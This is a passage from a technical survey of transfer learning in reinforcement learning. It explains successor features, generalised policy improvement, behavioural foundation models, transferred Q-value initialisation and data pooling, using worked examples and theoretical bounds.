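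Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, survey many such measures and consider the benefit of transfer itself to be the best measure of similarity. This benefit can be measured only after the transfer, so it can't be used to choose a source. Measures based on models can rank the sources in advance, but Visús and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that the top-ranked source is similar enough to help. They suggest combining the two approaches by starting with a ranking based on models, then adjusting the source's influence as evidence from the target comes in.

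## Theory: reuse when only the reward changes

If the target differs from the source only in its reward, what the agent has learned about where its actions lead is still true. The agent can't reuse that knowledge from an ordinary value function, which combines rewards and dynamics into a single number. Successor features keep them separate. For example, a delivery robot would store how many parcels and letters it expects to deliver instead of their total worth.

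### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w.$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happened in a transition, such as how many parcels and letters the robot delivered. The weights $w$ are what each of these is worth, and only they differ between tasks. Because $w$ is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum that defines $Q$:

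$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_{t+1}\cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2}\cdot w + \dots\big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are a vector containing the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They generalise the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which counts future visits to each state.

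Suppose the robot has two actions, with $\psi = (5,1)$ for the first and $\psi = (2,4)$ for the second. If only parcels earn reward, so $w = (1,0)$, the actions are worth 5 and 2, and the robot takes the first. If only letters earn reward, so $w = (0,1)$, the actions are worth 1 and 4, and the robot takes the second. A robot that had stored only the values 5 and 2 could not calculate 1 and 4.

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features replace the reward, so the agent can learn them with TD methods. To find $w$ for a new task, it regresses the observed rewards on the features, which is much easier than learning a value function.

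However, successor features belong to a particular policy. The 4 in the example is the number of letters the robot delivers if it takes the second action once and then returns to its old routine, which it may have learned when only parcels earned a reward. A routine designed for letters might deliver ten. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two main limits of the approach. The first is that successor features evaluate an old policy quickly under a new reward but don't directly give the best policy for that reward. The second is that someone has to choose the features in advance and may leave out something important.

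### Generalised policy improvement

An agent with several source policies can evaluate all of them under the new weights. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that if the values are exact, the new policy does at least as well as every source policy from every state. If the values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the new policy can do worse than the best source policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

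The new policy can also be better than all of its sources. Take the five-cell corridor with two exits again, at a discount of 0.9. One feature records entering cell 5 and the other entering cell 1. The agent has learned two policies, "always right" and "always left", and the target pays 1 in cell 5 and 1.1 in cell 1. The return of each policy is:

| Start | Always right | Always left | Generalised policy improvement |
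|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cell 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

The combined policy goes left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 4, which is optimal.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how much this policy loses compared with the best policy for the new task $i$, when the sources are the best policies for tasks $j$:

$$Q^*_i(s,a) - Q^\pi_i(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

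Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. The rewards of tasks $i$ and $j$ differ by at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert$ at each step. The general bounds on value differences and lost reward imply that the best policy for $j$ loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times this amount in task $i$. Generalised policy improvement does at least as well as that policy, apart from the error term.

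Like the other worst-case bounds, this one is loose. In the two-exit corridor, the nearest source weights are about 1 away from the target's, so the bound allows a loss of about 20. The actual loss is zero, and no return exceeds 1.1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 at this discount, the agent would need a source task whose weights were within 0.005 of the target's. The distance is still useful for managing memory. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing new successor features only when a task's weights are far enough from all those already stored.

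### What the guarantee assumes

**The dynamics are the same**, including the discount and the places where an episode ends. Moving the goal of the one-exit corridor from cell 5 to cell 1 also moved the end of the episode. Successor features learned in the source would be wrong in that target, because they describe runs that pass through cell 1 and stop at cell 5.

**The features can express the reward.** Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, relax this assumption. For a target reward $r$ that the features can't express, they take a nearby reward $r_i$ that the features can express, and prove that the loss is at most

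$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max|r - r_i| + \min_j \max|r_i - r_j| + \epsilon\Big).$$

The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the target moves away from what the features can express. One proposal is to use the rewards of the source tasks as the features. The successor features are then ordinary action-value functions, one for each source policy under each source reward. An agent with four source tasks stores sixteen of these functions and can evaluate its policies on any weighted sum of the four rewards.

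**At least one source policy does something useful in the target.** This condition can fail even when the source rewards can express the target reward. In the 2018 paper's example, every object in the source tasks has a negative reward. These rewards can express any target in which objects are worth collecting, but the best policy in every source task is to stand still, so the agent has no useful behavior to combine. A similar problem arises in the two-exit corridor if the agent knows only "always right" and the target gives a reward only in cell 1. From cells 3 and 4, both actions have a value of zero because "always right" never reaches cell 1 from there.

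### Experiments with shared dynamics

The 2016 paper tested successor features in a simulated space with four rooms, where the agent collected good objects, avoided bad ones and walked to a goal. The values of the three object classes changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. The agent kept learning in every task, so this is source-augmented transfer.

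One version of the agent received features that predicted the rewards exactly, while others learned approximate features from the first 20 tasks. The versions with learned features seemed to reach good performance faster. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent a denser signal to learn from.

In the second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four of 12 targets. During training, its performance also improved on the other eight, although no policy was trained for them. The designers used the negative distances to all 12 targets as features, so the features already included the reward for every test task. The experiment therefore tests whether four source policies are enough, but not whether the features can express an unexpected reward.

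The 2018 experiments use a 3D room that the agent sees as first-person images. Each of four types of object has its own reward. When the agent learned only the weights $w$ for a new task, it performed well almost immediately, even in tasks with negative rewards, which it had never encountered in training. Learners that had to find a new value function took much longer, but in some tasks they eventually matched or overtook that agent. A third version, which started from the transferred policy and also learned a new one for the task, did best in almost all the tasks.

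Barreto and colleagues then repeated the test with source tasks that couldn't express different rewards for the third and fourth types of object. This hurt transfer in some tasks that needed such a difference, but the effect was generally small.

### When the dynamics change as well

Successor features depend on the source's transitions, so a new $w$ can't correct them if the target responds differently to the agent's actions. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats the source's successor features as noisy measurements of the target's. It combines these with measurements from the target in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function from nearby data points and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It assigns the source data a larger noise variance, so target data count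 for more where they are available.

Their bound on the loss has two more terms than the bound for changed rewards. The first grows with the difference in transition probabilities multiplied by differences in value between the environments. The second reflects the model's remaining uncertainty and shrinks with more target data. The agent can't calculate the first term before learning because it contains the target's optimal values.

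They tested the method in three settings, where each agent had 1,000 target observations to adapt and then stopped learning:

- a 10-by-10 maze, with 12 random mazes as sources;
- balancing a pole on a cart, where the pole was 0.5 metres long in the source and 3 metres in the target;
- collecting objects on a grid, where the target added 5 percent random movement and a cell that ended the run with a penalty.

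In all three settings, the method beat both fine-tuning the source's successor features on the same observations and searching for a linear map from the source's features to the target's. The maze is weak evidence about dynamics because the agent can walk through its obstacles for a penalty of 50, so moving them changes the reward but not the effect of an action. None of these comparisons includes a learner trained from scratch, so they show which of the three ways of adapting works best but not how much the source helped.

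*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known transition features, just as the reward is a weighted sum of reward features. The transition weights could describe friction or wind, for example. A new environment then has one set of weights for the reward and another for the dynamics, and the agent can use both without further learning. However, the calculation applies the target's dynamics only to the first step and assumes a source's dynamics after that. The paper's bound includes a term for this mismatch, which shrinks to zero as the source dynamics approach the target's.

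On a grid with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for a standard version of successor features. The same network reached 86.8 percent when only the rewards had varied in training and 91.3 percent when only the dynamics had. The 2021 bound was already a guarantee for successor features when both reward and dynamics change, though Nikulski and colleagues know of no guarantee earlier than their own. Theirs has the advantage of not requiring the target's optimal values, because it measures the mismatch in dynamics by the distance between weights.

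### Bounding target values from source values

The Dollar-Euro grid is a simple case where the source policies are of little use to generalised policy improvement. Some final cells pay 1 in dollars, others pay 1 in euros, and a mixed cell pays 0.6 of each. An agent trained on dollars heads for a dollar cell, and one trained on euros heads for a euro cell. If the target task rewards both currencies, the mixed cell is worth 1.2, but neither source policy was trained to reach it.

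Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, use the source values to rule out actions instead. They assume that the dynamics stay the same and that the target reward is a known function of the source rewards. For each source, the agent stores the optimal values $Q^*_i$ and the values $Q^\mu_i$ of the worst possible policy, which it can learn by training on the negative of the reward. If the target reward is a weighted sum of the source rewards, with weights $c_i \ge 0$, then

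$$\max_i \Big[c_i Q^*_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j Q^\mu_j\Big] \;\le\; Q^*_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \sum_i c_i Q^*_i.$$

The upper bound holds because no policy can earn more of any source reward than the best policy for that reward. The lower bound holds because the agent can follow the best policy for one source reward and earn at least the minimum possible amount of each of the others.

For example, suppose the target reward is the sum of two source rewards. One action has best values of 5 and 4 and worst values of 4 and 3, so its target value is between 8 and 9. Another has best values of 3 and 4, so its target value is at most 7. The agent can rule out the second action before taking any steps in the target task, without losing the optimal policy.

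The result doesn't cover negative weights directly. But the best values for a negated reward are the worst values for the original reward with the sign reversed, so the agent can treat the negated reward as a source.

For nonlinear functions, Vora and Zhang offer only approximate bounds. If the function is positive and increasing, they apply it to the optimal values for the absolute source rewards, and use the result as the upper bound and its negative as the lower bound. These bounds can fail even in the one-exit corridor. Every reward there is 0 or 1, so cubing the rewards changes nothing, and the value of going right from cell 2 is still 0.81. But the method cubes that value and gives an upper bound of 0.53. An agent that relies on such bounds may rule out the best action.

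If the agent knows the function only up to some noise, but knows the noise's range, it can widen the bounds accordingly, though it will then rule out fewer actions.

The method tightens its initial bounds with repeated Bellman updates, which require the source rewards and a list of the states each action can lead to. In tests with weighted sums, Q-learning with the remaining actions converged faster than both ordinary Q-learning and learning that started from successor features. On the Dollar-Euro grid and a racetrack, successor features seemed to mislead the learner, although it found the optimal policy after more training. Ruling out actions helped less when actions had more possible outcomes, when the combination was nonlinear and when there was more noise.

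When every action had a single outcome, the upper and lower bounds both equaled the correct values, and the agent needed no learning in the target. But in that case the list of reachable states and the rewards form a complete model, so the agent could have found the solution by planning, without any source values.

### Behavioural foundation models

So far, the source policies have come from tasks with rewards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one that instead trains without rewards in one fixed environment, and then immediately provides approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. Many of these models learn features $\phi$, a policy $\pi_z$ for each task vector $z$, and the successor features of each policy. Training draws many values of $z$ and optimizes $\pi_z$ for the reward $\phi \cdot z$. This largely removes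 the need for source tasks that happen to suit the new task, but the other two assumptions remain.

Researchers usually find the task vector $z$, which encodes a new task, by least squares on a set of states labelled with their target rewards. They call this zero-shot because the agent needs no experience of acting in the target and its policies and successor features stay fixed, although the reward labels are target data. If the features can express the reward and training was perfect, the policy is optimal. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the features can express the reward, the error in the successor features bounds the policy's loss.

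When the features can't express the reward, least squares may choose a bad policy. Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 1 in nine ordinary states with a reward of 0.2 and −1 in a goal state with a reward of 1. Least squares gives $z = (9 \times 0.2 - 1)/10 = 0.08$. The reconstructed reward is 0.08 in the ordinary states and −0.08 at the goal, so the agent avoids the goal. Any negative $z$ would have ranked the goal first, but with a larger squared error.

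In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) bound the loss by the product of the largest error in the reconstructed reward and the difference between how often the chosen policy and the optimal one visit each state. A wrong reward therefore does no harm if the chosen policy still visits each state as often as the optimal one. Their method adjusts the least-squares vector so that high-reward states stand out from low-reward ones.

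In one maze task from OGBench, a set of simulated control problems, this raised one model's success rate from 48.1 to 67.3 percent and another's from 77.5 to 88.8 percent, without changing the models. The method improved the average for all five types of feature tested, but it did not improve every task. In another maze, the second model's success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent.

Tu and colleagues justify the method by observing that rewards with a similar ranking usually lead to similar behavior, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. The corridor with a bonus for every step is a counterexample, because the bonus keeps the ranking of the rewards but makes it best never to enter the goal.

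### What online adaptation adds

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether these models contain better policies than the ones least squares selects. They kept the policy network fixed and searched for a better task vector $z$ while the agent acted in the target. They therefore had to search over only hundreds of components rather than the network's millions of parameters. Across four models and 64 simulated tasks, the search improved performance by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes.

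One of their two algorithms keeps the source critic $\psi \cdot z$ and trains a small second critic on the part of the reward that the features miss. The other tries nearby task vectors for a fixed number of steps and uses the source critic to estimate the rewards after that. This algorithm avoids the early drop in performance common when agents fine-tune a pretrained policy, but it has to return repeatedly to states the agent has visited, which is easy in a simulator and hard on a physical robot.

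Sometimes there are no labelled states to start from, for example when the reward comes from a user's reactions. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) lets the model explore instead. At each step, the algorithm picks a task vector whose policy either is expected to earn a high reward or visits features whose weights are still uncertain, and then updates its estimate of $z$. On a 9-by-9 grid with noisy rewards, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 observations, whereas labelling every state would take 81 labels. All the test rewards were weighted sums of the model's nine features, and the researchers say the method can't proceed if the features don't encode the reward.

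### Shared bases for policy and value

In behavioural foundation models, the policy is a network that takes $z$ as an input. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* instead builds the policy and the critic each from a small set of basis functions, and uses the same coefficients for both. The paper tests this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk in eight directions. A new task is a direction, given as a two-number vector, which a network turns into coefficients in a single pass. This requires no rewards from the target, but it works only for tasks that someone can describe in the same form as the training tasks. The robot also walked in directions between the eight it had trained on, with limited loss of performance.

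The method doesn't require a known breakdown of the reward into features, but the reward in this experiment nearly has one. Its main part is the robot's movement along two axes, weighted by the two numbers that describe the direction. Only a small penalty for moving sideways doesn't fit this form. The experiment is therefore close to the case that successor features already cover, and is only weak evidence about rewards that don't break down this way.

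If no description is available or the first coefficients are poor, the agent can adjust the coefficients by TD learning. Because the policy and critic share them, each update immediately changes the robot's behavior. In the experiments, the robot adapted within a few steps. Adjusting the coefficients by policy gradient, which directly follows their estimated effect on return, worked less well.

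## Theory: when a transferred starting point speeds up learning

An agent that copies the source's values and keeps learning in the target gradually replaces them. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$ updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

If the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers the step size $\alpha$ at a suitable rate, its estimates converge to the target environment's optimal values from any starting point. A bad initialisation can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change the final values.

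### How long the starting values last

With a step size of 0.1, each update keeps 90 percent of the old estimate. After 22 updates, the direct weight of the starting value is $0.9^{22}$, or about 10 percent. Starting values also have an indirect influence, because each update uses the estimated value of the next state, which has its own starting error. Suppose the task never ends, the discount is 0.9 and all the estimates are too high by the same amount. Each round of updates, one for every action in every state, then keeps 0.9 of the error and adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of it through the next states' estimates. The error therefore shrinks by only 1 percent per round and takes about 230 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

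Wang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Target Transfer Q-Learning and Its Convergence Analysis*, show that with a step size of $1/n$ in round $n$, the initial error falls at least as fast as $1/n^{1-\gamma}$, up to a constant factor, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound guarantees a tenfold reduction only after more than ten billion rounds, because the steps become tiny long before the error is gone. Starting with a smaller error can therefore save many rounds.

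### When a low value blocks learning

In the two-exit corridor, cell 1 gives a reward of 0.6 and cell 5 gives a reward of 1. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.81. Suppose the copied values are all correct except the value of going right from cell 2, which is 0.5. A purely greedy agent goes left from cell 2, receives the predicted 0.6 and never tries the action whose value is wrong. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover this agent, because the agent doesn't keep trying every action. An agent that acts at random in 10 percent of its steps goes right on 5 percent of its visits to cell 2. With a step size of 0.1, it needs four such tries, or about 80 visits, to raise the value above 0.6.

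Now suppose that going right has the correct value and going left has a value of 1.5. The greedy agent goes left, receives 0.6 and lowers its estimate. After 14 tries it switches to going right. An overestimate leads the agent to try the action and correct the estimate, while an underestimate keeps it from trying the action.

In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once, according to earlier results cited in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011). If the environment is deterministic and the starting values are optimistic, the time is polynomial.

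### Starting values and shaping rewards

Wiewiora proves that for tabular Q-learning, reward shaping with the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting Q-values. The function $\Phi$, called the potential, can be the state-value function learned in the source environment.

Let learner A start from $Q_A$ and receive the bonus, and let learner B start from $Q_B(s,a) = Q_A(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receive only the ordinary reward. After the same step, learner B's error is

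$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q_A(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - Q_A(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, it can come out of the maximum. This leaves

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_A(s',a') - Q_A(s,a),$$

which is learner A's error. Both learners change their estimates by the same amount, so the difference between their tables is still $\Phi$ and the argument applies again to the next step. If they choose actions only by the differences between values within a state, they also behave identically. Greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and softmax choice, which favours higher-valued actions, all meet this condition.

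A potential that depends only on the state adds the same amount to the starting value of every action in that state, so it doesn't rank the actions. Suppose the agent uses the one-exit corridor's exact values as the potential in an identical target. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving right in every cell and between −0.073 and −0.19 for moving left. If all Q-values start at 0, left and right have equal Q-values in each cell until the agent tries left there.

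*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates the effect on a 25-by-25 grid, where the benefit of a perfect potential depended on the starting Q-values. The best starting value is slightly below the shaped value of the optimal actions, which in the corridor means between −0.073 and 0. With that start, the value of moving right rises above the alternative the first time the agent tries it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding for agents that explore with occasional random actions. Shaping does not directly affect how fast these agents learn, which depends instead on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential.

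The potential must depend on the action to transfer the ranking of actions as well. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar, 2018) uses the source $Q$ both as starting weights and as a potential $\Phi(s,a)$. With such a potential, the learned values are too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so the agent must add it back before comparing actions.

The equivalence still holds for a neural network if the agent adds the source values to the network's output as a fixed function, because the errors and gradients are then the same. It fails if the agent copies the source network's weights, because two networks that output the same values can still change differently after the same error if their internal features differ. An update for one state also changes the values of others, so training can erase useful source values in states the agent has not yet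 visited. Copied weights may also make a network slower to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. DQInit, a method for deep networks, keeps the transferred values outside the network.

### Optimistic values from past tasks

An agent that faces a series of tasks with the same states and actions can use the values it learned in past tasks to choose optimistic initial values for the next one. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues study this in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for R-Max, which LRMax builds on, and Delayed Q-learning. Both algorithms start every value at the maximum possible and guarantee, with high probability, that the agent makes only a limited number of clearly suboptimal choices.

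Starting values below the maximum preserve the guarantee as long as no action starts below its true optimal value, and they reduce exploration. In the one-exit corridor with a discount of 0.9, the maximum is 10. If moving left from cell 4 starts at that value, the agent has to test it. If it starts at its true value of 0.81, the agent can skip it, because moving right is worth 1.

The lowest start that is safe for every possible task $M$ is the maximum of the tasks' optimal values:

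$$Q_{\max}(s,a) = \max_M Q^*_M(s,a).$$

The agent can't calculate this without knowing every task. MaxQInit, the method that Abel and colleagues propose, uses the highest value the agent has learned in any past task. It begins to do so only after

$$t \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

tasks, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest task and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a value that is too low. For 21 equally likely goals and a 5 percent risk, this comes to 62 tasks. The proof considers one state and action at a time, though, and seeing all the goals takes longer. After 62 tasks, the chance that the agent has met all 21 is only about one in three. Actions that the agent has rarely tried keep the maximum value, which makes up for part of this gap.

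Taking the maximum also makes the method sensitive to outliers. Suppose the goal was in cell 5 in 99 of 100 past tasks and in cell 1 in the other. The maximum is 1 for going left from cell 2 and 0.81 for going right. In the next task with the goal in cell 5, a greedy agent that starts in cell 2 with a step size of 0.1 makes nine useless trips to cell 1 before it first turns right. It repeats these trips in every such task, however rare the outlier is. The guarantee requires some of this caution because the new task might be another outlier. But rare tasks also lower $p_{\min}$, so the agent must wait longer before it can use the method. MaxQInit is the earlier method that gave no benefit until the twelfth task in Lecarpentier and colleagues' test of LRMax.

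Abel and colleagues tested their method on an 11-by-11 grid with seven possible goals. With Q-learning, the method did better than starting from the maximum or from the values of the average task. With R-Max and Delayed Q-learning, it matched or beat starting from the maximum.

The average task's values are a better guide for an agent that can't learn, because the optimal policy for the average task is the best fixed policy when only the rewards vary. But that policy can be a poor basis for exploration. In a maze with twelve corridors and a goal at the end of one, the policy always enters the same corridor, so it finds the goal in one task out of twelve. After about 60 steps, it had done worse than choosing actions at random.

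### Log-normal values for sparse rewards

*From Task Distributions to Expected Paths Lengths Distributions* (2025) proposes a less extreme starting point for tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. If every move succeeds, an action that leads to the goal in $H$ steps has the value $\gamma^{H-1}$, whose logarithm is $(H-1)\ln\gamma$. So if $H$ is normally distributed across tasks, the logarithm is too, and the value is log-normally distributed.

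The method, LogQInit, estimates the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the logarithm of each state-action value across past tasks. It then starts the new task from the median of the resulting log-normal distribution, $e^{\mu}$, or from its mean, $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. If an action was 11 steps from the goal in one past task and 31 steps in another, its values at a discount of 0.9 were 0.35 and 0.04. MaxQInit would start from 0.35, a simple average from 0.20, and LogQInit's median from 0.12, which is the value at a distance of 21 steps.

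For environments where moves can fail, the paper multiplies the discounted reward by the probability of each step on the most likely path. This leaves out the value of trying again after a failed move. If moves in the one-exit corridor fail 10 percent of the time, the formula gives cell 1 a value of 0.48, but the true value is 0.70. The error weakens the argument for a log-normal distribution but doesn't affect the starting values directly, because LogQInit fits them to learned Q-values. The argument also assumes that the success probabilities along the path are independent and that the path is long enough for the sum of their logarithms to be roughly normal.

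The main test used a 30-by-30 grid where the goal's coordinates were normally distributed around a central point. After 100 source tasks, the median version earned more reward over 200 new tasks than the other ways of setting starting values, except when the goals were so close together that all the methods gave nearly the same starting values. MaxQInit did worst, and its values became more irregular as the goals spread out. It would have needed about 4,754 source tasks by its own formula.

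In a second test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the amount of noise in its movement varied between tasks. The median version did best at low noise and the mean version at high noise. The source training took a lot of computation, with 100 tasks of 500,000 episodes each for every noise level. Both tests stored values in tables, and the tasks suited the assumption that path lengths are normally distributed. Starting from the median also no longer guarantees optimism, since by definition the median is too low in about half of the tasks.

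### Learning with advice that may be wrong

MaxQInit keeps its guarantee only if every action's starting value is high enough. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, show that a weaker condition is enough for an algorithm that treats the source values as advice. They measure regret, which is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than one that acts optimally from the start.

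Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among 100 actions, one with an average reward of 1 and the other 99 with an average reward of $1-\Delta$. If the advice assigns every action a value of $1-\Delta$, it is wrong only about the best action, but it doesn't identify which action that is. The worst-case regret still grows in proportion to $100/\Delta$, as it does without advice. If the advice is wrong only about one of the inferior actions, the regret is about $1/\Delta$, because the agent has only one misleading value to check.

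The advice must not underestimate the value of the best action in any state. Golowich and Moitra call such advice a distillation of the optimal values. It may be wrong about all the other actions, as long as it rates few of them at or above the best action's true value. These misleading entries, together with any overestimates of the best actions, form the fooling set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps of learning, the usual worst-case regret grows with $\sqrt{SAT}$, apart from logarithms and factors for the length of an episode. With advice that meets this condition, the size of the fooling set replaces $SA$. If the fooling set contains 100 of 10,000 state-action pairs, the bound on the regret falls by a factor of ten.

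An agent usually can't tell in advance whether its advice meets the condition. The algorithm therefore explores for a while without relying on the advice, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how long. In the bound for good advice, this exploration contributes $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the usual regret. For arbitrary advice, the bound is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the usual regret. With $\lambda = 0.01$, perfect advice can therefore reduce the regret bound by a factor of ten, but bad advice could increase it by the same factor. The algorithm limits negative transfer but doesn't rule it out. The result applies to tables of values, and the paper proves it without testing the algorithm in experiments.

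### Using the source inside each update

Target Transfer Q-Learning, Wang and colleagues' method, uses the source values after the start as well. Its update is

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = \Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big)Q_n(s,a) + \tfrac1n\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{source}}(s',a')\big],$$

as long as the source values are closer to the target's optimal values than the agent's own estimates are. After that, the agent uses its own estimates. This switch is the safe condition. Without it, the agent would settle on the target reward plus the discounted source value of the next state, and would never correct the error in the source values.

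Let $\beta$ be the largest error in the source values divided by the largest error in the agent's current values. Over $n$ rounds, the initial error then falls at a rate of $1/n^{1-\gamma\beta}$ instead of $1/n^{1-\gamma}$. If the source's error starts at a hundredth of the agent's, $\beta$ stays below 0.1 until the agent's error has fallen tenfold. At a discount of 0.9, that fall takes about 13 rounds instead of ten billion, according to this part of the bound, which leaves out sampling noise. The gain shrinks as the agent's error approaches the source's.

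The agent can't observe either function's error, so the algorithm compares their Bellman errors in the target. This test can choose the wrong function. For example, in a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.9, a function whose values are all too high by 1 has a Bellman error of 0.1. A function that is exact except for one inferior action, whose value is 0.15 too low, has a Bellman error of 0.15. The algorithm would choose the first function, although its largest error is almost seven times as large.

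In experiments on random environments with 50 states, the method learned faster than Q-learning from scratch, whichever source it used. Wang and colleagues don't compare it with copying the source values at the start, which would give the agent the source's accuracy immediately. Their analysis also assumes that the agent updates every action in every state in each round, so it doesn't cover the exploration problem in the two-exit corridor.

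### Pooling source and target data

If the source's data are still available, the agent can use them to learn the target's values directly. Chen, Jordan and Li (2022) do this in *Transferred Q-learning* for tasks with a fixed number of stages, such as a course of medical treatment. They assume that the target's Q-values are a weighted sum of $p$ features, of which only $s$ matter, and that the source and target rewards differ by another weighted sum, whose weights add up to at most $h$ in absolute value.

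The method works backwards from the last stage. For each source transition, it adds the observed source reward to the target's estimated value of the next state, a step called re-targeting. Only the immediate reward comes from the source task, so errors from the source's later rewards don't build up. The method estimates one set of weights from the source data and corrects it with the target data. The method requires the source's transitions to lead to the same expected next-stage value as the target's.

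With $n_0$ target runs and $N$ source runs, the squared error that each stage adds is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{s \log p}{n_0} \ \text{ from scratch, and } \ \frac{s \log p}{N} + h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n_0}} \ \text{ with transfer.}$$

With 100 features (seven of which matter), 50 target runs, 5,000 source runs and $h = 0.2$, the bound is 0.64 for learning from scratch and 0.07 for transfer. With 50,000 target runs, learning from scratch has the smaller bound, at 0.0006 compared with 0.008 for transfer.

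In a simulated two-stage task with two actions, an agent trained on 30 target runs alone chose the right action 55.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding 40 source runs raised this to 96.5 percent. With 70 target runs, the agent was right 90.5 percent of the time from scratch and 100 percent of the time when it also had 80 source runs. The source and target were very similar, since their rewards differed in only one weight, by 0.2.

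Chen, Chen and Jing (2024), in *Data-Driven Knowledge Transfer in Batch Q∗ Learning*, extend this approach to tasks without a fixed end. Their method repeatedly fits a common Q-function to the data from all the tasks, then uses each task's own data to estimate a correction, because the common function approximates an average of the tasks' Q-functions. In their simpler theorem, all tasks have the same transitions and $h$ bounds the difference in rewards. A second theorem also lets the transitions differ and includes that difference in $h$.

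If $n$ is the total number of samples from all tasks and $n_0$ is the number from the target, the estimation error can fall from $\sqrt{p/n_0}$ to $\sqrt{p/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. To get the full benefit, the agent needs enough target data to estimate the correction, roughly $n_0 \ge n^2h^2/p^2$. With $p = 100$ and $h = 0.1$, it needs about 100 target samples when the total is 10,000, and about 10,000 when the total is 100,000. Adding source data therefore helps little unless the target data grow much faster.

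### Transferring features instead of values

Two environments can have very different values but the same underlying structure. For example, several rooms may have the same floor plan but different wall colours and goals. An agent with a camera could learn to recognise its position in the source rooms and then learn new values for those positions in the target.

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this with low-rank decision processes, where the transition probabilities have the form

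$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s').$$

Here $\phi$ and $\mu$ are vectors of length $d$, which is much smaller than the number of states. For any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state is

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a) \cdot \sum_{s'} \mu(s')V(s') = \phi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

An agent that knows $\phi$ and the rewards therefore has to learn only the $d$ numbers in $w$ for each step of an episode. Unlike successor features, $\phi$ doesn't depend on a policy, and $\mu$ can differ between environments, so the dynamics can change as well.

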